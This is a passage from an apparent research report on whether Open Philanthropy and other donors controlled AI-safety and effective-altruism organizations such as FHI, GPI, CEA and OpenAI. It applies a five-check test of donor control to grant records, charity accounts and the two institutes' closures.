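The count also increasingly misses newer funders. Manifund publishes a comparison of AI safety funders whose 2025 giving adds up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving and SFF account for 78% of that, but only 57% of the giving expected in 2026, because the comparison includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy and $100 million each from two other funders. These forecasts change quickly. An earlier version of the same table, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, listed $350 million from Longview and less than half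 as much from SFF. Still, a 2026 count that uses only the old databases will miss much more than before.

The *EA Grants Database*, launched in February 2026, gathers the major funders' published grants in one place, which saves a lot of searching. All of its data comes from what the funders already publish, so a match between the site and a funder's own list doesn't independently confirm either one.

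Late disclosure can change both the total and the conclusion. The sale of Wytham Abbey was completed in April 2022, but Open Philanthropy didn't publish its grant until February 2023. In between, Gleiberman asked CEA to confirm the purchase. CEA asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the title deeds from the public land registry. Researchers can check building purchases this way, but salaries have no equivalent registry.

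*Historical EA funding data* first reported that effective altruism's grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The author withdrew the finding after adding estimates for unpublished grants and figures from two more funders. If the combined table is also missing half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants to Oxford and the Bay Area, it omits about $39 million, and nobody outside the funder can say how that money was split between the two places.

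## Setting a test for donor control

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of the recorded money in both Oxford and the Bay Area, but that gives them control only if they, or the people who choose grants for them, can decide what the recipients do. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its largest award to FHI and its first grant to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) mention no formal power of this kind, but its 2017 grant to OpenAI in San Francisco came with a board seat.

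Personal ties gave Open Philanthropy more influence in Oxford than its grant terms did. Two of its grantmakers investigated grants to CEA while they were trustees of CEA's charity.

### Why money gives a funder power

Resource dependence theory explains how an outside body gains power over an organization by supplying something it needs. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, developed the theory with case studies of Israeli managers and American defense contractors, both of whom had to deal with governments. TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory*, an online guide for researchers, lists three factors that determine the supplier's power:

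- **Importance:** how badly the organization needs the resource.
- **Discretion:** how freely the supplier can give it, withhold it or attach terms.
- **Alternatives:** whether the organization could get it elsewhere.

Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource can be a small part of an organization's costs and still be critical if the organization couldn't function without it. For example, a small grant that pays an institute's only administrator may give a funder more power than a large grant for extra fellowships.

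Donors also depend on the groups they fund. A donor who wanted to pay for AI risk research in 2016 had few established groups to choose from, which gave those groups some bargaining power.

Nienhüser concludes that studies of real organizations support the theory well. But he points out that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organization will comply with a funder and when it will resist. The organization might do as the funder asks, hide information, look for other money, or invite the funder's people onto its board to keep them friendly. Dependence therefore shows that a funder could have influence, but finding out whether the funder used it takes other evidence.

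### The five checks

| Check | Evidence for control | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | The funder can appoint or remove a board member | The recipient chooses its whole board |
| Conditions | Payment depends on the funder approving topics, staff or publications | The recipient sets its own plans |
| Income share | The funder supplies over half the income and reserves are low | The recipient could run for a year without the funder |
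| Dual role | One person recommends the grant and holds office at the recipient | That person stood aside, or other people decided |
| Change in work | The recipient changed its work after the funder asked, and gives that as the reason | The recipient had already planned the change, or refused and kept its funding |

The threshold of half an organization's income is a judgment call. It comes from Open Philanthropy's 2017 plan to keep its support below 50% of CEA's budget.

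A finding of control needs evidence from the last check and at least one other. A funder that has a board seat and provides 60% of a charity's income may never have changed anything the charity does, in which case it has only the opportunity for control. A charity that rewrites its plans after a small donor's suggestion was probably persuaded rather than controlled. Oxford and Bay Area organizations are under shared control only if the same funder meets this standard in both places.

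### The OpenAI board seat

The clearest formal means of donor influence on record is the board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would take the seat and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money would buy.

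The grant was for general support, so a general-support label doesn't rule out a formal means of donor control. OpenAI isn't in the earlier tables of Bay Area organizations. Adding it would raise Open Philanthropy's Bay Area total from $117.4 million to $147.4 million.

The seat also shows that a donor's formal power can have little to do with how much a grantee depends on its money. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3% of the up to $1 billion that OpenAI's original backers had offered. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding but acknowledged that this was "less true of other grantees in this space", and the groups that depended on it more had given it no seat.

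It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. But the commenter couldn't show what the leaders would have done without him, and described such seats as normal for major early backers. On this evidence, the grant passes the board seat check but not the check for changes in work.

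OpenAI may have gained influence over Open Philanthropy too. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI was gaining a public endorsement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

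Open Philanthropy's descriptions of FHI's 2018 award, GPI's 2018 grant and CEA's 2017 grant don't mention a similar term. FHI and GPI were part of the university, so they had no legal board of their own to offer a seat on. Open Philanthropy said it wrote about the OpenAI grant largely because of its size and "unusual structure", which suggests seats were rare. The full grant agreements are private, though, so this doesn't prove that the other grants had no such term.

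A funder can also influence who runs an organization without a board seat. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik considered the choice of executives the main way outsiders control organizations. When CEA appointed an executive director in 2019, it reported that Open Philanthropy's chief executive had given the search committee extensive advice and contributed to its final recommendation to the trustees. That is better evidence of influence than anything in the grants' published terms, although the trustees still made the appointment.

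### Conditions in the Oxford grants

The only published condition on FHI's 2018 award was the one about hiring. According to Open Philanthropy, the largest parts of the award were for a training program led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, for biosecurity researchers, and for FHI's AI governance team. These choices affected which parts of FHI grew, but it is unclear from the published description whether FHI or Open Philanthropy proposed them.

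GPI's 2018 grant gave the funder less discretion because it promised five years of general support. According to Open Philanthropy, GPI planned to hire three early-career researchers and two operations staff, rent a larger office, host visitors and hold seminars. The money went through Americans for Oxford, which makes the final decisions about its gifts.

CEA's 2017 grant was also for general support, but Open Philanthropy planned to review it every year. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* describes a likely renewal of between $1.25 million and $2.5 million, depending on how CEA's projects turned out. Open Philanthropy planned to ask how many people had taken Giving What We Can's pledge and whether CEA's conferences were better organized and its marketing less aggressive. None of this restricted how CEA could spend the money it already had, but a director hoping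 for a renewal would probably treat those questions as instructions.

### Working out an income share

Effective Ventures' British charity, which housed CEA, is a good test case because it publishes yearly accounts. The funder's share is its grant, converted to pounds, divided by the charity's income for the year. The grants below are for CEA, and the income figures come from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK).

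| Year to June | Grant | In pounds | Charity's income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7,500,000 | £5.4 million | £18.7 million | 29% |
| 2024, older amount | $8,951,781 | £7.0 million | £31.7 million | 22% |
| 2024, newer amount | $23,153,562 | £18.1 million | £31.7 million | 57% |

The conversions use $1.39 to the pound for 2021 and $1.28 for 2024, the rates in Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI in 2021 and to the AI Governance Initiative in 2025.

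The last two rows almost certainly describe the same May 2024 award. An entry that Open Philanthropy updated in October 2024 gives the lower amount, while Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)*, updated in April 2025, gives the higher one. Whether the charity passes the 50% check depends on which entry the reader uses.

Some of the added $14.2 million (about £11.1 million) may belong to the next financial year. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* shows only £11.24 million of donations and legacies for the year to June 2025. If the whole increase fell in that year, all other donors together gave less than £200,000, which is hard to believe, so at least part of the increase probably belongs elsewhere. Some could have gone to the American charity, since only the older entry's web address specifies the British one.

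Other grants raise the share. If Open Philanthropy's $5,026,513 for EA Funds in December 2023 also went to the British charity, the highest estimate for that year would be about 70%. Open Philanthropy most likely supplied more than half, which fits the earlier finding that it provides most of this charity's income.

CEA itself may have depended on Open Philanthropy more than this. The charity's income also included donations to projects such as EA Funds and Giving What We Can, and those donors may not have been willing to pay for CEA's conferences.

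A single year can be misleading, because the charity's income reached £140.6 million in the year to June 2022 and fell to £12.1 million three years later. A £10 million grant would have been 7% of its income in the first year and 83% in the second. Reserves also matter. In June 2024 the charity had assets of £43.3 million, more than a year's spending, but a year later it had £17.8 million, less than six months' spending. Some of those assets may have been buildings or money for particular projects, so the charity probably had less than these totals available for general spending.

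### Grantmakers with two roles

Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy, and he was one of CEA's founding trustees. When CEA announced its 2017 grant, it disclosed that Beckstead, the grant's investigator, was also on its board, according to Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). His main roles were:

| Date | Work for a funder | Connection to the recipient |
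|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Investigated $2.5 million for CEA | Trustee |
| October 2017 | Investigated $3.75 million for MIRI | None found |
| February 2018 | Investigated $3.1 million for GPI | None found |
| July 2018 | Investigated $12.3 million for FHI | Former research fellow |
| 2018 | Investigated £2 million for CEA | Founding trustee; check whether still on the board |
| November 2021 to November 2022 | Chief executive of the FTX Foundation, running its Future Fund | Trustee of Effective Ventures, which received FTX money |

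Open Philanthropy names Beckstead as investigator of the £2 million grant without mentioning his connection to CEA. He left the boards of both Effective Ventures charities on 23 August 2023. He had taken no part in many of their decisions after FTX collapsed, which made it hard for him to contribute.

The table also gives the best evidence of shared decision-making between Oxford and the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* names Beckstead as the investigator, as do the descriptions of the FHI and GPI grants. These three grants, awarded within ten months, now total $19.1 million, so his opinion mattered a great deal in both places. But an investigator recommends grants, and nothing in these descriptions shows Beckstead telling MIRI or FHI what to study.

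Claire Zabel had a similar dual role. She became a trustee of the British charity in 2019, and in 2020 she investigated two Open Philanthropy grants for CEA's program to start new projects. Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* includes an October 2024 filing that she was no longer a "person with significant control", a legal label for someone with substantial voting or appointment rights in a company. The label is worth searching for, but here it described Zabel's own position at the charity and doesn't show that Open Philanthropy held those rights.

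Eli Rose worked at Open Philanthropy when he joined the American charity's board in 2023. At that point all four of its trustees were current or former Open Philanthropy staff. Rose moved to the British board in February 2024, three months before the large CEA grant. The published entries for that grant don't name an investigator, so outsiders can't tell whether he had any part in it.

Dual roles can favor the recipient as easily as the funder. A trustee has a duty to act in the charity's interest, and someone who helped found a charity may be too generous when assessing it. Effective altruism was also a small movement in 2017, so it would have been hard to find a grantmaker who knew CEA well but had no ties to it.

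One remedy for a conflict of interest is to have several people decide on the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* lists a committee as the investigator, and the committee's combined judgments determined the $7.5 million total. A committee makes one member's conflict less serious, provided the others don't simply defer to that member.

### When the recipient changes course

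CEA's response to its 2017 grant shows how hard it is to identify the effect of a funder's wishes. Open Philanthropy thought that some of CEA's conferences had favored prestige over intellectual content, that its marketing was too aggressive, and that its research hadn't been very useful. CEA publicly answered each point.

| Concern | What CEA did | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Planned to hire another full-time events employee | Moderate: the grant also made hiring affordable |
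| Marketing | Cut back heavily, then decided it had gone too far and planned to advertise more | Mixed |
| Research | Closed several projects and brought a separate research team closer to the rest of CEA | Weak: the changes took place over the previous year |

The marketing case is the most informative. CEA said it had cut back its marketing because of feedback from both Open Philanthropy and members of the community. It then partly reversed the change, and announced this in the same post in which it thanked Open Philanthropy for the money. An organization that felt bound to obey its funder would hardly have done that. The exchange is good evidence that CEA took Open Philanthropy's opinions seriously, but not that Open Philanthropy controlled it.

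### Influence without orders

Funders can also shape research without asking for anything, if researchers guess what they want. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticized what it called the "techno-utopian approach" to studying human extinction, arguing that the approach mixed moral values into its analysis of risk. The paper also described how much of the field's money came from a few wealthy donors. Its figure of over $14 million for Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI matches only the first three awards, so it understates FHI's dependence.

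In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer described how colleagues reacted to a paper she wrote with Luke Kemp. The paper went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, roughly half of whom Cremer and Kemp had chosen because they expected skepticism. Some reviewers engaged carefully with the arguments, but others tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars warned privately that people who criticized leading figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether those fears were justified.

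The funders replied that they weren't. Beckstead, who had recently moved to the FTX Foundation, wrote that such criticism wouldn't count against the two or their institutions in his funding decisions. Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had warned the two did not speak for it. The philosopher William MacAskill, another of CEA's founders, offered to help find money for critical work, and the head of EA Funds was interested in funding it.

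One commenter thought the paper made too many claims with too little argument, and that this explained much of the hostility. Funders need to be able to turn down weak work. But weak argument can't fully explain the warnings Cremer described, which were about money and would also have applied to a better paper.

The episode doesn't show donor control, because no funder asked for anything, nobody identified a lost grant, and the paper came out. It does show that when there are few alternative funders, researchers who expect one funder to decide their future may censor themselves, even if that funder would have welcomed the criticism. The public replies may have reassured some researchers but came too late for anyone who had already abandoned a paper.

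Cremer also wanted to break up large funders and give more people a say in how money is distributed. *How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes her as later saying she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting any of her suggestions adopted. Her complaint about who holds power in the movement is fair, but refusing to reform a funding system is different from punishing its critics.

Abraham Rowe's *On deference to funders* (2025) describes a more direct kind of influence. Rowe saw one organization make a major change in strategy after about three sentences of feedback from a funder, without discussing it with anyone. Two leaders told him they had adopted a funder's position although one or both didn't fully understand the argument. Rowe published this as a low-confidence draft without naming the organizations, and much of his experience was in animal advocacy, so the draft can't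 count as evidence about Oxford or Berkeley.

People who replied to Rowe disagreed about the cause. Ozzie Gooen thought organizations deferred to Open Philanthropy more because it was powerful than because they respected it. Another commenter warned that people who change their plans for money may later convince themselves that the new plans were right all along. Asking directors whether they agreed with the funder is therefore a poor test, and a plan dated before they spoke with the funder is much better.

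Rowe also argued that funders often hear less bad news than other people in the field, because charities fear losing their grants. This limits funders' control, since they can't direct work they don't know about. It also means that charities may sometimes follow a funder's wishes only in their reports to that funder.

### The funders' case

Funders can point to how much they let recipients decide. CEA expected to pass on about half of its 2017 grant to projects and local groups of its own choosing, which a funder determined to direct the work would be unlikely to allow. Much of Open Philanthropy's money for Oxford and the Bay Area was general support, and it often went to organizations that were already doing the work.

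The OpenAI grant and CEA's yearly reviews show the limits of that defense, because both combined general support with other ways to exert influence.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was often reluctant to supply too much of an organization's funding, and it tried to avoid this with CEA by capping its share at 50%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges similarly reward charities for finding other donors, and its use of recommenders spreads decisions among more people.

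Large grants can undermine these efforts by discouraging other donors. CEA expected a $2.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy to leave it only $1.5 million better off, because some large individual donors would give less. If those donors would otherwise have given a hypothetical $3 million, Open Philanthropy's grant would have made up 45% of the combined total. Cutting their giving by $1 million would raise that share to 56%, even though the grant stayed the same size.

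### Why selection and control look alike

Suppose a donor gives $1 million in general support to each of five groups that study AI risk. Three quite different histories could produce the same five rows in a database:

- All five groups already studied AI, and the donor liked their work.
- Two of them studied pandemics until the donor privately offered them money to switch.
- Those two switched before applying, because they had noticed what the donor usually funded.

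In the first case, the donor only selected the recipient. In the second, the donor controlled it, and in the third, the donor influenced it without requesting anything. All three cases would have the same recipient, amount and purpose, and the donor would provide the same share of the recipient's income.

The groups' earlier work could distinguish the first case from the other two. MIRI, for example, had worked on AI for about 16 years before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, so the money can't explain its choice of subject. It might still have affected which AI questions MIRI studied or how many people it hired. Telling a private offer from a lucky guess is harder and usually takes emails, meeting notes or testimony from people who were there.

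A dominant donor can decide what a field studies by selecting which groups to fund, even if it controls none of them and no recipient changes its mind. If it supports five AI groups and turns down five that study pandemics, the pandemic groups may close, and students will then find jobs only in AI.

To measure that effect, a researcher would need to compare funded groups with similar unfunded ones, but grant databases list only successful applications. Open Philanthropy has said that it turns down most of the opportunities it considers and that outsiders usually guess wrong about its reasons.

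## Checking the test against two closed Oxford institutes

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the recorded money for both FHI and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), but it doesn't meet the test for control at either. The University of Oxford meets the test at FHI. In 2020 its Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, even though much of the institute's largest grant was unspent. The university closed FHI in 2024.

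FHI turned to AI about six years before Open Philanthropy became its main funder, but GPI published most of its AI work after several years of Open Philanthropy's support, which makes GPI the harder case.

### Where FHI's money came from

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists FHI's main sources of income. Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, warns that the history is neither unbiased nor complete.

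| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, technology program | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a company that insures insurers | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to FHI's researchers | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
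| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3 million |

Sandberg says 60% of the funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The first four rows total about £4.2 million, split in almost the same percentages.

That split leaves out some of FHI's early money, including a European Union project and grants from the Future of Life Institute. Adding those grants, worth about £1.2 million at the time, would cut the Martin School's share from 60% to 47%, though the school was still the largest early funder.

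*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, says Elon Musk gave FHI £1 million for AI research in 2015. A gift that large can't be part of the £760,000 from private individuals. It was probably part of the Future of Life Institute's grants, which Musk's money funded, so adding it to the table would count it twice.

Open Philanthropy's two awards were worth up to £14.9 million, more than three times the total of the first four rows. Including its later grants, it awarded about $22.7 million for FHI. The Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council and SFF's donors together awarded about $5 million, so Open Philanthropy's share was about four-fifths. Other funders would need to have given another $17.7 million to reduce that share to half.

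### What changed in FHI's research

FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was the European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement. By 2010 that work was winding down. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, which Sandberg treats as the start of the institute's turn to AI. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

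Open Philanthropy's money can't have caused the change, because the change came first. The Martin School's money might have helped, since FHI secured a second grant from the school in 2011 to study long-range technological change. But the grant didn't require work on AI, and Bostrom's chapter was already under way.

When the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed, it published a list of key papers that gives a rough picture of what changed later. Counts from the list exclude papers written before FHI existed and an AI paper that the list repeats under human enhancement.

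| Subject | Papers through 2016 | Papers from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential and catastrophic risk | 10 | 3 |
| Human enhancement | 4 | 0 |
| AI safety | 4 | 4 |
| AI governance | 1 | 8 |
| Biological risk | 0 | 4 |

FHI chose these papers in hindsight, and some of the 2017 ones must have begun earlier. Even so, FHI's work on AI governance and biological risk clearly grew after Open Philanthropy began funding the institute, and some of the money was for those two subjects.

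It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy asked for this growth. According to Sandberg, FHI took up AI governance because its researchers realized that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. An FHI paper had modeled a race between AI developers as early as 2013. Sandberg also says that Open Philanthropy's unrestricted funding left FHI free to expand as it saw fit. As a former employee writing a retrospective on the institute, he had little reason to say that its main donor gave orders, but no other source reports this either.

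FHI's earlier funders had steered it more openly. Amlin asked the institute whether one mistake could ruin many insurers if they all relied on the same catastrophe models. Ough writes that Amlin's funding obliged FHI to do this research. Sandberg says it was not a natural fit, and FHI eventually handed it to another Oxford group. He also quotes a comment from FHI's early years that a lack of unrestricted money forced it to chase academic grants and do less relevant work.

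Amlin, which provided about a fifth of FHI's early income, therefore passes the checks for conditions and changes in work, at least for one project. Open Philanthropy provided four-fifths of the later money but isn't known to have dictated the subject of any project, so how a funder restricts its grants can matter more than how much it gives.

### The freeze and the unspent award

FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In late 2020 the faculty stopped it from taking on staff or research scholars and froze its fundraising. The faculty sometimes allowed hiring exceptions, but by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to Ough.

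The 2018 award was the largest donation in the faculty's history at the time. Sandberg says a large part of it remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later blocked them, but he doesn't give the amount.

Open Philanthropy may never have paid the roughly £4.2 million that depended on hiring, and this report's totals already exclude that money. If FHI also left some of the other £9.2 million unspent, the totals overstate what the award achieved.

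In practice, the hiring condition strengthened the faculty, although it looks like donor power. FHI couldn't hire without the faculty's approval, so the faculty could determine how much of the donor's money arrived.

The faculty's restrictions also didn't stop every award. In 2021, during the freeze, Open Philanthropy awarded $3.1 million for the Research Scholars programs. The money may have supported scholars who were already there, or the faculty may have allowed an exception.

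Other donors ran into the same problem. During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this went down badly at Oxford. It isn't clear what Open Philanthropy said to the vice-chancellor, but it was unable to get the freeze lifted.

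GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and Open Philanthropy kept funding it. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving, as well as joining one of Oxford's colleges or moving to the physics faculty. They were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford, which a donor could not replace the way it could replace a salary or an office.

### Two grants through Effective Ventures

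During the freeze, Open Philanthropy paid some of FHI's costs through Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for administration and operations in 2021 and $1,835,390 for office space in December 2022, together about a tenth of its awards for FHI.

Money sent by this route could pay the rent and, presumably, administrators employed by the charity, but it could not create university posts or extend university staff contracts. When Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles at FHI, left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

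University rules applied to FHI's staff even inside Trajan House, the building they shared with Effective Ventures' projects. University employees weren't allowed to use the building's nap room. After FHI closed, university staff told the building's other occupants to keep out of FHI's empty office.

Open Philanthropy had made the office grant only 16 months earlier. The grant kept some of its value because the other organizations that shared the space were still there, but it couldn't keep FHI open.

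### Two accounts of FHI's closure

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. It blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty and said that the faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

The university gave little explanation. It told Cherwell that closing FHI was a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution to their field. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had closed FHI after doing so. Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

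The university had suspended Bostrom in early 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. That August it told him it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. According to Bostrom, the university also said the email had nothing to do with the closure. The suspension, which barred FHI's director from contacting his colleagues for months, still shows how much authority the university had.

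FHI caused some of its own trouble. Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics and sent messages that other parts of the university took badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the scholars program, wrote when he resigned in 2021 that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another former colleague, thought that being uncooperative had badly hurt FHI. Most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side, because the faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough.

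A commenter in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* had heard, in what they called gossip, that the conflict came largely from attempts to expand through GovAI and the scholars program, which meant hiring many junior people. If this is true, Open Philanthropy's money, which paid for both programs, may have contributed to FHI's closure. That would be an unintended effect of a large grant and wouldn't show that the donor controlled FHI.

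### GPI's grants

GPI started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million pledged by two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy added a supplement in 2019 and now lists its first award at £2,410,953, so the supplement was probably about £400,000.

80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important* reported that GPI was trying to raise about £1 million more because Open Philanthropy usually wouldn't fund an organization's whole budget. It disclosed that two of 80,000 Hours' trustees worked at GPI.

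Open Philanthropy eventually awarded GPI $17.6 million. Private pledges were worth about $2.6 million, so other funders would need to have given another $15 million for Open Philanthropy's share to fall to half. Open Philanthropy therefore probably provided most of GPI's income, though GPI had no published accounts of its own to confirm this.

GPI's last listed award was in October 2023, when Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling £2,395,000 for operating costs, through Effective Ventures and the university. It didn't say how much went through each. Nobody has reported a freeze at GPI, so a payment through Effective Ventures doesn't prove that a donor was trying to get around the university. For an institute in Trajan House, it may have been a convenient way to pay some of the bills.

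Grants for operating costs can give a funder a different kind of power, because an institute can drop one research project and continue, but it can't easily manage without the people who run payroll and organize its events. If Open Philanthropy had threatened to stop paying these costs, GPI would have had good reason to listen, but no public record suggests such a threat.

### Did funding shape GPI's research agenda?

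In late November 2024, the Global Priorities Institute (2024) published separate research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. These agendas replaced one that covered only philosophy and economics. The philosophy agenda now included AI and the possible moral status of digital minds.

A commenter asked how GPI could afford to broaden its work. Open Philanthropy had given it about $3 million every six months until October 2023, but had listed no grants since. GPI had also skipped its fellowship program that year, and the commenter had the impression that it had paused hiring postdoctoral researchers.

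Eva Vivalt, GPI's director, acknowledged that money was tighter and that this affected some decisions. But she said the list of grants was misleading because GPI had other funders, its grants could cover many years, and the dates online didn't match when it had applied for or received the money. She said GPI had skipped the fellowship mainly because it took up too much of its researchers' time, and that the agenda was broader because of recent hires and a wish to give guidance to researchers elsewhere. The commenter accepted the correction.

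Vivalt knew the finances better than any outsider, though a director also has reason to reassure people about an institute's future. The dates support part of her answer. She had already said in *Current plans as the incoming director* that GPI would refresh its agenda. Refreshing an agenda doesn't necessarily mean broadening it, but the work began before Open Philanthropy's grants stopped.

Open Philanthropy's influence is harder to judge at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). GPI had been receiving money from Open Philanthropy since 2018. It lists 13 philosophy papers on risks from AI, all from 2023 or later, and its dated papers on digital minds are all from 2024 or later. Unlike FHI, GPI could have moved toward AI to please its donor.

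There are other good explanations. Interest in AI rose almost everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and academic papers can take years to publish. GPI also published work that questioned the case for its funder's priorities. In 2023, for example, Alexandrie and Eden argued that reducing extinction risk isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. If GPI had chosen its topics to please Open Philanthropy, it would have had little reason to promote that conclusion.

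### GPI's closure

GPI's closing page gives no reason for the decision to close it in July 2025, and the university doesn't appear to have published one. Ough had cited GPI as a similar but academically more conventional institute that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, though it outlasted FHI by only 15 months.

GPI may have closed for lack of money. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant was for four years, so it would have run out in about 2025, and Vivalt had said that funding was tighter. She had also resigned for personal reasons, leaving GPI with an acting director. The university could have had its own reasons for closing GPI. This evidence is too weak to establish why GPI closed, and FHI's conflict with the faculty is not evidence that GPI had one.

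Some of the work is continuing in London. Andreas Mogensen, whom the Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* lists among its leaders, now heads a similar group at the London School of Economics (LSE). LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertises two research posts, each funded for four years. At the lowest advertised salary, the two posts would cost about £346,000 over the four years, before pensions and other expenses.

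The advertisement doesn't name the donor, if there is one. It lists the ability to do research on advanced AI as desirable but not essential, so whoever is funding the posts hasn't made AI a requirement.

### Which checks pass

| Check | Open Philanthropy at FHI | Open Philanthropy at GPI | The university at FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | None found | None found | Passes: it had authority over the director |
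| Conditions | Weak: part of one award depended on hiring | None found | Passes: it could block hiring and fundraising |
| Income share | Mixed: over half, but with money unspent | Probably over half; reserves unknown | Fails: most money came from outside |
| Dual role | Weak: a former fellow investigated a grant | Weak: an investigator later wrote a paper with a GPI researcher | Doesn't apply |
| Change in work | Fails | Fails | Passes |
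| **Control** | **Not shown** | **Not shown** | **Shown** |

Neither institute had a governing board, so the first row covers whoever had comparable authority. GPI had a board of advisers, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Onora O'Neill and the economist Michael Kremer, but they were academics, not representatives of its main donor.

Income share is the most borderline check for FHI. Open Philanthropy provided far more than half of its recorded funding, but the check also depends on whether reserves were low. FHI had planned reserves of £1 million and couldn't spend all of the 2018 award, so it could probably have survived a year without new money from Open Philanthropy. It did, however, need the faculty to hire anyone.

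The dual roles all involve Nick Beckstead, who investigated both institutes' 2018 grants. FHI's list of key papers includes one he published in 2015. He and GPI's Teruji Thomas also published a philosophy paper in 2024. These ties may have made him sympathetic to both institutes, but neither gave him authority over their research.

The university passes the check for changes in work because FHI's staff cited university rules as their reason for dropping the forecasting expansion and moving GovAI out. The faculty's hiring rules affected the research. Sandberg says they made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from fields outside philosophy, which limited who could work on FHI's questions. Nobody has reported that the faculty told FHI what to conclude about AI.

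The table has no column for the university at GPI. The university had the same formal authority there, but without a public explanation for the closure, we can't tell whether it used that authority to change GPI's work.

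## Checking the test where funders withdrew

Open Philanthropy did not meet the test for control at FHI or the Global Priorities Institute, but it did at Wytham Abbey, Effective Ventures' former conference venue near Oxford. Open Philanthropy paid for the house, agreed beforehand that it could ask for a sale, and had asked for one by April 2024. Effective Ventures recovered about 40% of the purchase price.

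Lightcone, in Berkeley, lost Open Philanthropy's support at about the same time but kept its venue, Lighthaven. It shrank and turned to its readers and customers for money. In 2026 it received its largest yearly total from SFF, nearly all of it from Moskovitz.

### A grant and a loan

| | Wytham Abbey | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | April 2022, for £14.9 million | November 2022, for $16.5 million |
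| Source of the money | Grants from Open Philanthropy | A loan from Tallinn's company |
| Cost to event organizers | Free | Organizers pay |
| Who decided its fate | Effective Ventures' board, at Open Philanthropy's request | Lightcone |
| Outcome | Closed in 2024, sold in November 2025 for £5.95 million | Open, and close to covering its costs in 2025 |

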